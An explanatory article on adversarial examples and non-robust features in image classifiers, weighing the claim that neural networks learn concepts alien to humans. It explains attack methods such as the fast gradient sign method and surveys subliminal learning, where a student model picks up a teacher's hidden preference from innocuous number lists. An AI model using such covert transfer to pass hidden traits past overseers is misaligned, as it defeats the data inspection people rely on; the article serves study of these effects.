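# Non-robust features as evidence that neural networks learn alien concepts

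## Non-robust features and the argument built on them

A non-robust feature is a pattern in data that helps a machine-learning model predict the right answer but that a very small, deliberate change to the input can reverse. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, programs that take the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers they use, called weights. These networks label some standard collections of photographs more accurately than people do. Yet anyone who can inspect such a network can usually make it give a wrong answer with high confidence by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice.

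Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, take this as a sign that neural networks use concepts humans do not share. Others see only a difference in training data, senses or network geometry. Much of the dispute depends on what "feature" means in the original research and what it takes for a feature to count as a concept.

### How a small change fools a classifier

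Training starts from a large set of pictures with correct labels. The training process compares the network's answers with the labels, computes a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. A standard model is trained only in this way. The loss depends only on how accurate the answers are, so the network may learn any method that makes them accurate.

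In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept a network's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network give a label of their choice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, labelled a series of ordinary photographs as ostriches after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise has a much weaker effect. When the researchers added so much noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right, but a carefully chosen change about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. An altered picture often fooled other networks too, including some trained on an entirely separate set of pictures. Researchers call this transfer, and it was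 an early hint that the weakness is related to the data and isn't just an accident of one network.

The change added to the input is called the perturbation, usually written δ, and its maximum permitted size is ε (epsilon). Most studies apply this limit to each pixel separately, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled a network called GoogLeNet with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces their best-known example, a picture of a panda that the network classified as a gibbon after the perturbation was added. A larger ε fools the network more often but makes the change easier for a person to detect, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples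 Library* (2016) notes. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one public leaderboard ranks classifiers at an ε of 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps between black and white. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took most of its models from that leaderboard.

How can changes this small matter? The recipe that Goodfellow and colleagues devised, the fast gradient sign method, works out for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and then moves each pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

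x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its label, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel. Suppose for simplicity that the network's output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the sum grows with n, which is large for a photograph.

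The same calculation supplies a partial remedy. In adversarial training, the network trains on altered pictures together with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea a more general form, as two problems, one inside the other:

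min over weights of E[ max over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The inner problem is to find the most damaging perturbation of each picture, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights until even that perturbation does little harm. To solve the inner problem, they took many small steps of the kind described above, returning to the permitted range whenever a step left it. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, still labelled 46% of pictures correctly under this attack, which was a good result in 2017. A network trained this way is called a robust model, though it is robust only to the kinds of perturbation it was trained to resist.

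### What counts as a feature

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that a perturbation acts on patterns in the picture that actually predict the label, and that the network learned them for that reason. They defined their terms precisely for a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1 (dog or cat, say).

- A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that over the whole data set the number has mean zero and variance one. How furry the animal looks could be a feature. So could a weighted sum of ten thousand scattered pixels that nobody would think to name.
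- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, which means that it tends to be high when the label is +1 and low when the label is −1.
- A feature is robustly useful if E[min over permitted δ of y·f(x+δ)] is positive. The minimum represents an adversary who picks, for each picture, the permitted change that does the feature most harm. The feature has to predict the label even then.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails under that attack, so that the average turns negative and the feature points to the wrong label.

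In this scheme, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features and uses the sign of the total to choose a class. Standard training sets the weights based only on how useful the features are for predicting the label. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

Human perception enters these formulas only through the set of permitted changes, which researchers choose so that people will not notice them. If they choose well, people cannot see the change that reverses a non-robust feature, but the definition does not settle whether people can see the feature itself.

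### An example in numbers

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised an artificial data set simple enough to analyze by hand. Each item has one visible feature and many faint ones. Suppose the visible feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label y 90% of the time (they use 95%). Suppose also that there are a hundred faint features, each an independent random number with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1, so each averages slightly above zero when y is +1 and slightly below when y is −1.

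The sign of one faint feature matches the label only 62% of the time. Averaging all hundred cancels most of the noise, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√100, or 0.1, while the mean stays at 0.3y. The average is normally distributed, and its mean is now three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, well above the visible feature's accuracy.

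Suppose an adversary can shift every number by up to 0.6. Pushing each faint feature 0.6 against the label moves its mean from 0.3y to −0.3y, so the average is now wrong as reliably as it was right before. The same push moves the visible feature from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, so it keeps its sign and remains as accurate as before.

| | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
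|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One faint feature | 62% | 38% | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Average of the hundred | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The last two columns use the 2019 definitions. For the visible feature, y·f(x) is +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.8, and the attack subtracts 0.6 from that. The average of the faint features has a variance of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10 over the whole data set. Scaling it to unit variance means dividing by √0.10, or about 0.316, which gives 0.3/0.316 ≈ 0.95.

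A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely very little on the visible feature. In the best possible classifier for these data, the visible feature shifts the log-odds of the label (the natural logarithm of the odds) by about 2.2, while the faint features together shift them by about 18 on a typical item. More data would not change this. Tsipras and colleagues proved a general limit on accuracy under the attack. When the visible feature is right 90% of the time, any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on ordinary data gets at most 9% right under the attack. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely mainly on the visible feature instead. For a simple linear classifier and slightly stronger faint features (a mean of 0.4y is enough), they proved that adversarial training produces a model that is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, the same as the visible feature alone.

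A shift of 0.6 is large compared with a feature whose value is 1, but a smaller shift is enough when there are more faint features. Ten thousand of them, each with mean 0.03y, give the same 99.87% accuracy, and a shift of 0.06 reverses them.

The definitions also include some unintended cases. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one counts as useful and non-robust. In the numerical example, we could take another quantity that is unrelated to the label and varies by only 0.1, multiply it by ten, and add it to the visible feature. The mixture still predicts the label because its visible part does, but an adversary who shifts the fragile part by 0.6 moves the mixture by 6, which outweighs everything else. All the predictive value here comes from the visible feature. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but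 replied that their training experiments rule out such mixtures even though their definitions do not. An argument from non-robust features to hidden patterns therefore has to rely on the experiments, because showing that a feature is non-robust does not establish that its predictive value comes from a hidden pattern.

### From features to alien concepts

Researchers connected adversarial examples with concepts almost from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and compared what they do learn to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks sound only from the usual viewpoint. Mądry and colleagues wrote in similar terms in 2017. Both groups were describing a network that never properly acquired the concept of a panda. The 2019 account made another reading possible. If perturbations act on patterns that predict the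 label, the network has learned something true about pandas that people may not know.

David Krueger argues in this second spirit in *Reasons not to trust AI*, a post from April 2026. Common Dreams describes him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI. The post is a sketch of a position, written for a blogging residency where about 55 people committed to publishing at least 500 words every day that month, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *links for april 2026* (2026). Krueger told a reader that he allowed himself an hour or two for each piece.

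He argues against the claim that AI systems deserve more trust than people because they behave better. In *Inkhaven*, a list of planned posts, he had already proposed to answer this claim by arguing for a stronger prior that humans are trustworthy. The post uses examples such as the bar exam. If a person passes, others can infer a good deal about what else that person knows, but they can infer much less if an AI passes. He thinks this is partly because AIs seem to have "alien concepts", and he calls their vulnerability to adversarial inputs a primary piece of evidence for this. He writes that AIs are sensitive to features that people may find incoherent or not notice at all, even when the AI otherwise seems to understand the concept quite well.

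Krueger does not spell out how the evidence leads to the conclusion. The inference has to run roughly like this:

1. Image classifiers rely on non-robust features.
2. People cannot perceive those features.
3. To rely on a pattern that people cannot perceive is to have a concept that people lack.
4. What holds of image classifiers in this respect holds of more capable AI.

Reliance on non-robust features has the firmest support of the four. The arithmetic above shows why training for accuracy alone would produce it, and Ilyas and colleagues found it with real photographs by training networks on pictures in which only such features matched the labels. They also cautioned that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature, so being easy to fool does not prove that a network has found a predictive pattern.

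The claim about perception needs separate evidence, because a small ε ensures only that people don't notice the change. In the numerical example, a person with a calculator could average the hundred faint numbers and do as well as the classifier. Experiments are needed to determine whether human vision does anything similar with faint patterns in photographs.

Most of the difficulty lies in moving from perception to concepts, where it is easy to confuse features, percepts and concepts. A feature, in the 2019 sense, is any function from pictures to numbers; there are infinitely many, and most are of no interest. A percept is what a perceiver takes in on a particular occasion, such as the colour of the orange on the table. A concept is a way of grouping things that a thinker can carry from case to case and reason with. Someone who has the concept of a dog can apply it to a photograph, a bark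 or a sentence, and will expect any dog to eat and to have had a mother. A person can have a percept or the matching concept without having the other. Someone deaf from birth can become an expert in acoustics, with a thorough concept of pitch, and many concertgoers hear a diminished seventh chord without having a concept of one.

So people may fail to perceive a pattern and still have, or be able to form, a concept of it. It is just as uncertain whether a network that uses a pattern has a concept to match. An experienced birdwatcher recognises a distant hawk by the way it flies, and a beginner has to wait for a look at the tail; they use different cues and mean the same bird. The average of the hundred faint features could be a cue of this sort, the network's own route to a category it shares with people. Or it could be a category in its own right, with further expectations attached to it,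 and only then would "alien concept" be the right description. Accuracy on a labelling task does not distinguish the two. (A reader of the post raised a related doubt, about differences in sensory processing, and Krueger called it a good point.)

Part of his argument holds either way. People generally cannot predict how an AI will go wrong on adversarial inputs, and that alone makes a good exam result weaker evidence about an AI than about a person. The claim about concepts matters more for certain problems in alignment theory. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world, and an ontology gap is a mismatch that leaves some of a model's concepts without a ready human translation. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many kinds of mind converge on the same useful summaries of the world. If this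 is true, ontology gaps should be small. A wide gap would make it harder to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is getting a model to report what it knows in terms that people understand.

Whether this argument applies to more capable systems depends on how closely they resemble image classifiers. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists object detection, speech recognition and language processing among the tasks where researchers have found the same vulnerability. The 2019 definitions apply directly to any model that takes in photographs, whatever else it can do. Text is a harder case. The definitions relate to human perception only because the permitted changes leave a picture looking the same, whereas a reader can see when a word in a sentence has been swapped. A language model that fails on an odd string of characters is fragile, but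 the failure alone is not evidence that it has found a predictive pattern hidden from people.

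## Training experiments with patterns people cannot see

The claim that image classifiers rely on non-robust features rests mainly on two experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones by hand, so the researchers used trained networks to separate the two kinds. In one experiment, they altered a set of photographs so that, as far as possible, only robust features predicted the labels. In the other, they made only non-robust features predict the labels. Both times, they trained a new network on the altered photographs with standard methods and tested it on unaltered photographs it had not seen.

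They limited the length of a perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the largest change to any one pixel. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

### Removing the non-robust features

The next-to-last layer of a network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer takes weighted sums of them to choose a label. Ilyas and colleagues treated these numbers as the features the network uses.

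They started with a robust model. For each training photograph, such as one of a dog, they picked another at random, such as one of a truck. They adjusted the pixels of the truck photograph in a thousand small steps until the robust model produced nearly the same list of numbers for it as for the dog photograph, and they labelled the result "dog". Whatever the robust model ignores in the truck photograph should stay roughly as it was. Because they picked that photograph at random, the parts that stay the same do not help to predict the label, so features that only a standard model would use lose their connection with the labels.

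For comparison, they built another data set the same way, but with a standard model instead of the robust one. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test photographs that each network labelled correctly.

| Training data | Training method | No attack | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
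| Built with the robust model | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Built with the standard model | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust data set withstood the weaker attack on 48% of the photographs, compared with 4.5% for one trained the same way on the originals. The result was similar when the new network's design differed from the robust model's, so the altered pictures did not simply encode that model's weights. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concluded that no part of the standard training setup, such as the network's design or the training algorithm, can fully explain adversarial examples, though they did not claim that the data explain everything either.

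Adversarial training still gave much better protection, partly because the altered pictures differ from ordinary photographs. Under the weaker attack, the new network correctly classified 62% of test pictures altered in the same way, but only 48% of ordinary ones.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on how much each pixel could change and found a further reason. Their network kept 42% accuracy at an ε of 3/255 but only 2% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained model kept 62%. They then used this network to build another data set in the same way. Pictures in the original robust data set look something like their labels, but the new pictures looked like the random photographs they started from. Crawford and colleagues inferred that the network had again picked up non-robust features from data designed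 to exclude them. In their view, the features a network uses depend on how it processes pictures as well as on its training data.

### Training on wrong labels

The pictures that Ilyas and colleagues built with the standard model also look mostly like their random starting points. Nearly all of the labels would look wrong to a person, yet a network trained on these pictures with those labels classified 88% of ordinary photographs correctly. However, unlike their other experiment, this procedure doesn't limit how far a picture may change, so visible traces of the labelled object could have entered.

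The researchers took a photograph, for example of a dog, chose a target class such as "truck", and added a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that made a standard model classify the picture as "truck". They then labelled the picture "truck", although a person would still see a dog. After doing this to the training photographs, they trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

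The experiment has two versions, which differ in how the targets are chosen. In the random version, each picture's target class is drawn at random, so what people see in the picture has no connection with its label. In the fixed version, each class moves one place along the list, so every dog gets the label "frog" and every frog the label "horse". The visible features then do predict the training labels, but a network that learned to go by them would fail the test because it would call ordinary dogs frogs.

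| Training data | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. Its figures are harder to compare with guessing because 118 of its 203 original categories are kinds of dog.

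How can a network learn to recognise dogs from pictures that show no dogs and have the label "dog"? The likeliest explanation is that a perturbation towards "dog" adds a faint pattern that real photographs of dogs also contain. If the perturbation merely exploited an accident in the first network, the new network would learn to look for something unconnected with dogs and would fail on ordinary photographs. (Preetum Nakkiran made perturbations of that useless kind on purpose, and networks trained on them did fail.)

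A further test of the fixed version shows which features the new network relied on more. On ordinary photographs, it gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label one place along, which it would give if it relied on the visible features, 16.2% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues then made the perturbations with a robust model. A small perturbation can hardly change a robust model's answer, so it should add few useful non-robust features. A network trained on these images gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted one 65.5% of the time.

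They also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers collected later to check whether results on CIFAR-10 hold up. The network trained on the fixed version got 44% right and the one trained on the random version got 55%, so the patterns were not specific to the original test set.

### Visible features in the random version

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a weakness in the version with random labels. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly, and a network may be able to learn from that shift when the labels are random.

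Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a visible feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation that can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature at first has no connection with them. After the perturbation, pictures labelled "cat" average 0.1 and pictures labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network that picks up this small difference can label ordinary cats and dogs perfectly, because in ordinary pictures the feature is a clear 1 or −1. If cats and dogs instead swap labels, as in the fixed version, the perturbation lowers the feature of a cat labelled "dog" only from 1 to 0.9. High values still go with the label "dog", so a network that relies on the feature will get ordinary pictures wrong.

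To measure the effect, Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly with random relabelling and 6.8% with fixed relabelling, which is worse than guessing. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) More complex robust features might account for more of the result with random relabelling. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to make the randomly relabelled pictures, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy, which is a similar sign of leakage. The experiment with fixed relabelling is therefore the better evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

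Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version of the experiment on five sets of medical images, with an ε of 4/255 for each pixel. Their networks scored well above chance on all five. They reached 59% on a set of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers did not run the fixed version, so some of this accuracy may come from visible features.

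### Transfer between architectures

If different types of network learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features for one network should also fool the others. To test this explanation of transfer, Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common type of network, to make a set of pictures with fixed relabelling, then trained five types of network on those pictures. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled standard models of each type.

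The types of network that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet's adversarial examples. VGG, an older design, learned relatively little from the pictures, and the adversarial examples fooled it less often. The trend was the same when the researchers counted only cases where the second network gave the particular wrong label the attack aimed for. Two fragile networks that failed on the same picture for unrelated reasons would seldom agree on the wrong label.

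The results make it unlikely that the patterns are accidents of a single network. But they cover only five types of network, all of them convolutional networks, which process pictures in similar ways. They don't show whether a very different kind of learner would find the same patterns.

### Copying one model into another

In another reply to the 2019 paper, Eric Wallace interpreted these results as a form of distillation, which means training one model to copy another from its answers. The wrong labels are the first network's answers to the altered pictures. Wallace showed that the method also works without altering the pictures. He took a network that reads handwritten digits, kept only the pictures it had misread, and used its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these pictures read ordinary digits much better than chance, although none of its training labels were correct.

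Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description. The experiments also worked between networks of different designs, so the new network had to be copying the old one's features rather than its weights. They suggested that in Wallace's own examples, a fairly accurate network may associate a green background with frogs and so label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on this mistake learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it classify real photographs of frogs.

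A green background is easy to see, however, so Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn a visible feature from labels that all look wrong to a person. The evidence that a feature is hidden therefore has to come from the limit on the perturbation.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of copying between language models, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than it had before this training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight further kinds of training data, including lists of ordinary words.

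This looks like a text version of the relabelled photographs, since a model again learns something specific from data that seem unrelated to it. The two effects differ in how well they transfer between kinds of model. Cloud and colleagues found that a student did not acquire the trait if its base model, the already trained model that researchers adapt, was different from the teacher's. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a similar result for a skill. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then trained students on its answers to general instructions. A student with the same base model as the teacher gained about 17 percentage points at counting letters. A student from another family of models, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had no special training.

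Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explained much of why this happens in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in a particular way. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student acquires nearly the same vector by training on the numbers the teacher generates. When they removed the vector's effect from the student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

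Such a vector has effects that readers would recognise, such as more talk of owls, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks. The changes in numbers depend on the model. Blank and colleagues tested this with two models, Qwen and OLMo. Adding a model's own vector for a trait generally made that model better at predicting numbers it had produced under the matching instruction. Adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had produced for the same traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise concludes that the data does not preserve the structure of the instruction's meaning.

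The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in models with public weights when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method known as LoRA, but not when they retrained all the weights. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 13% of answers, compared with 9% for the original model.

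Subliminal learning therefore adds little to the case that AI systems find real patterns that people miss. The numbers contain no information about owls, and only a model closely related to the teacher picks up the preference. By contrast, the patterns in the relabelled photographs transfer between different network designs and help a network label real photographs. Both properties matter as evidence because subliminal learning shows that a model can learn from data that looks meaningless without learning anything true about the world.

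The concepts that students pick up are also ordinary human ones, such as "cat", even though no person could read them in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a model that handles both text and images, and trained students on numbers alone. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images moved towards those of the thing the teacher was set up to favour, such as cats or the colour purple. In the cases they checked, the movement was about the same whether the teacher was set up to love the thing, hate it or merely think about it. In written answers, students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they love 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The students therefore mostly picked up the topic without the teacher's attitude to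 it.

### Different cues for familiar categories

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in their reply to the 2019 paper that non-robust features are one case of a wider rule that models use whatever correlations predict the labels, including superficial ones that people do not use. In their main example, which involved no attacker, researchers filtered ImageNet photographs so heavily that only the finest detail (the high frequencies) remained. The results look plain grey to people, yet a network trained on such pictures chose the correct label out of a thousand about half the time. This is good independent evidence that ordinary photographs contain useful patterns that people normally miss.

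Gilmer and Hendrycks also showed that increasing the contrast of the filtered picture makes the fine detail visible. For these patterns, at least, people miss the detail because its contrast is too faint for them to see.

They also warned that a robust model does not necessarily use the features people use. Adversarial training made a network less sensitive to fine detail, but it also made the network rely on other fragile cues and lowered its accuracy on pictures with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Light fog gives people much less trouble.

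Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the exchange in issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter, accepted the 2019 explanation even more fully than its authors did. Some adversarial examples come from overfitting, when a network fits accidents of its training examples. Shah expected overfitting to matter less as data sets grow larger and more varied. In his view, adversarial examples persist anyway because models use different features than people do.

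The training experiments support Shah's position on features. They show that networks can learn non-robust features and sometimes use them over visible ones, which is the first claim in Krueger's argument. They also give some support to the second claim, that people cannot perceive these features. Someone who studied the pictures with fixed relabelling and went by what they saw would learn to call dogs frogs, while the network learned to call many of them dogs. But the researchers did not test people on the task, and relied instead on the perturbations being small.

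This kind of experiment cannot test the third claim, that relying on such a pattern means having a concept people lack, because it measures only how often a network gives a photograph the label a person would give. A hidden pattern can therefore raise the score only if it correlates with dogs, trucks or some other category people already have. If a network also grouped pictures in a way unrelated to these categories, that grouping would not raise the 43.7% score, and the experiment would not reveal it.

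Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on copies of the medical test images with changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and compression. The accuracy of networks that had learned only from the relabelled images fell to slightly above chance on four of the five sets. On the tissue images, the accuracy of a network with ordinary training fell from 89% to 25%, while that of an adversarially trained one fell from 76% to 46%. The patterns in the CIFAR-10 experiments did carry over to newly collected photographs, but these were of much the same kind. A pattern that predicts the label only in sharp, clean images is probably a cue tied to one kind of image, and too narrow to count as a concept.

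## What the gradients of robust models look like

Researchers often draw a network's input gradient as a picture to find out which parts of a photograph the network responds to, since its test score doesn't show this. This gradient, the same one used in the fast gradient sign method, measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. It has one number for every number in the photograph, so it can be drawn as an image of the same size.

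Tsipras and colleagues plotted such gradients for standard and robust models in 2018. For colour photographs, their only processing was to clip values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The gradients of standard models looked like random noise, while those of robust models showed edges and other parts of the object that a person would consider relevant.

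Researchers also altered photographs by following the gradient for many steps, with a much larger ε than in training. With a standard model, this produced a noisy version of the same photograph. With a robust model, the photograph took on characteristics of another class and often looked like a member of it. They say such a model has perceptually aligned gradients, because the pixel changes that most alter its output look meaningful to people.

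As an explanation, Tsipras and colleagues suggested that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, so its features should end up closer to those of human vision. They described their experiments as "only exploratory".

### Matching one photograph to another

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked further inside the network, at the numbers from its next-to-last layer, which they call the representation R(x) of a picture x. They used the method that had produced the robust data set, changing a source photograph x₁ until its representation was as close as possible to that of a target x₂:

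x₁′ = x₁ + argmin over δ of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

This procedure is called representation inversion. As with the training pictures built this way, the result x₁′ looked like the target when the model was robust, but with a standard model it still looked almost exactly like the source, even though its representation matched the target's.

The next experiment limited how far the picture could move from the source. In the standard model, a small change brought the picture's representation close to the target's, but in the robust model this required a limit far larger than the ε used in training. Adversarial training had therefore affected the robust model's representations well beyond the immediate surroundings of each photograph. Inversion also worked for robust models when the search started from pure noise, and when the target belonged to a class missing from the training data.

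Another test changed a picture to make a single number in the representation as large as possible. With a robust model, the same recognisable thing, such as stripes, appeared whatever the starting picture. It also appeared in the test photographs that gave that number its highest values. With a standard model, the results were mostly meaningless to people.

Engstrom and colleagues took adversarial examples to suggest that networks use features "vastly different from what humans use, or even recognize", and presented the mismatched pairs of photographs as more direct evidence of the problem. Many readers interested in alignment reasoned similarly that, because robust training removes non-robust features and makes the gradients legible, whatever made the gradients of standard models illegible must be something people do not use. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of the field,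 reports the matching argument that robust models must have learned features closer to human cognition, but warns that such claims rest mostly on visualisations.

### Two opinions in the Alignment Newsletter

Issue 68 of the Alignment Newsletter covered this work in 2019. Its summariser, Cody, concluded that models fooled by adversarial examples are wrong only relative to human perception, not in an absolute sense. On this view, a noisy gradient shows that the model and humans see differently, but not which of them is better at finding what is really in a photograph.

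Rohin Shah agreed, but separated two claims that the paper had combined. He accepted that pictures with similar representations in a robust model also look similar to people. He found this surprising because robust training directly enforces only the converse, that a small change in the pixels makes a small change in the representation. A network could meet that requirement and still give nearly the same representation to two very different groups of pictures, such as certain dogs and certain snowdrifts. Inverting the representation of a dog would then sometimes produce a snowdrift.

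Shah was less convinced that the representations have the same meaning as human ones. The researchers had reported that adding the "stripes" feature to a picture of an animal made only the animal striped. When Shah tried the interactive version, much of the background seemed to him to become striped too. One would expect this from a feature that responds to stripes anywhere, without representing them as part of the animal's coat.

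He also pointed out that people who visualise features often shift the image slightly during the search, which favours features that survive imperceptible changes. Robust training has a similar effect, so clearer images are to be expected, but he found it very interesting that the researchers needed none of the other usual aids.

### Legible gradients from random noise

Adversarial training is not the only way to get perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, which replaces a network's answer to a picture with its average answer to many copies of the picture, each with different random noise:

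f̂(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

Researchers trained an ordinary type of network on noisy ImageNet photographs, without any adversarial examples, and estimated the gradient of its average output under noise from 20 noisy copies of a picture at a time. Following this gradient produced pictures that looked like the target class but often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping dishes. The changes were large, equivalent to shifting every color value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by about 26 of the 255 brightness steps. More noise in the smoothing tended to produce a single object, while less noise scattered parts of the object across the picture.

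Smoothing makes a classifier provably robust to small perturbations, so the result fits the idea that robustness and legible gradients occur together. But it weakens the explanation based on human vision, because the noise is equally strong in every direction and contains no information about what people notice. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) explains the effect with a theorem that connects training on noisy pictures with matching the network's gradients to those of the data.

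*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a fuller explanation along these lines. Almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Real photographs occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of possible pictures. A small step along this surface gives another plausible photograph, such as the same bird with its head slightly turned, while a step off it adds something that no photograph contains.

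For a very small step u, the output of a network f changes by about ∇f·u. If steps off the surface hardly affect the output, the gradient has almost no component in those directions and lies almost entirely along the surface. It then looks like a difference between two plausible photographs. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent for small noise. They also explained why training methods that penalise sensitivity equally in all directions would have this result. A classifier needs to respond to some changes along the surface to tell dogs from trucks, but it doesn't need to respond to changes off it.

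In experiments on CIFAR-10, models with little or no robust training were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. Stronger robust training reversed this, and the gradients became more legible. With still stronger training, the models also stopped responding to changes along the surface. Their accuracy then fell steeply and their gradients became less legible again. The pattern was the same across several training methods, including smoothing and a penalty on gradient size.

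This explanation makes the pictures much weaker evidence about human concepts. A legible gradient follows the ways in which photographs differ from one another, and any learner that captured those differences would have one, whatever its concepts. (The experiments did not ask people to judge legibility either. Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with those of an image-generating model, using a similarity measure computed from the internal activity of AlexNet. That measure has matched human judgements well in other research.)

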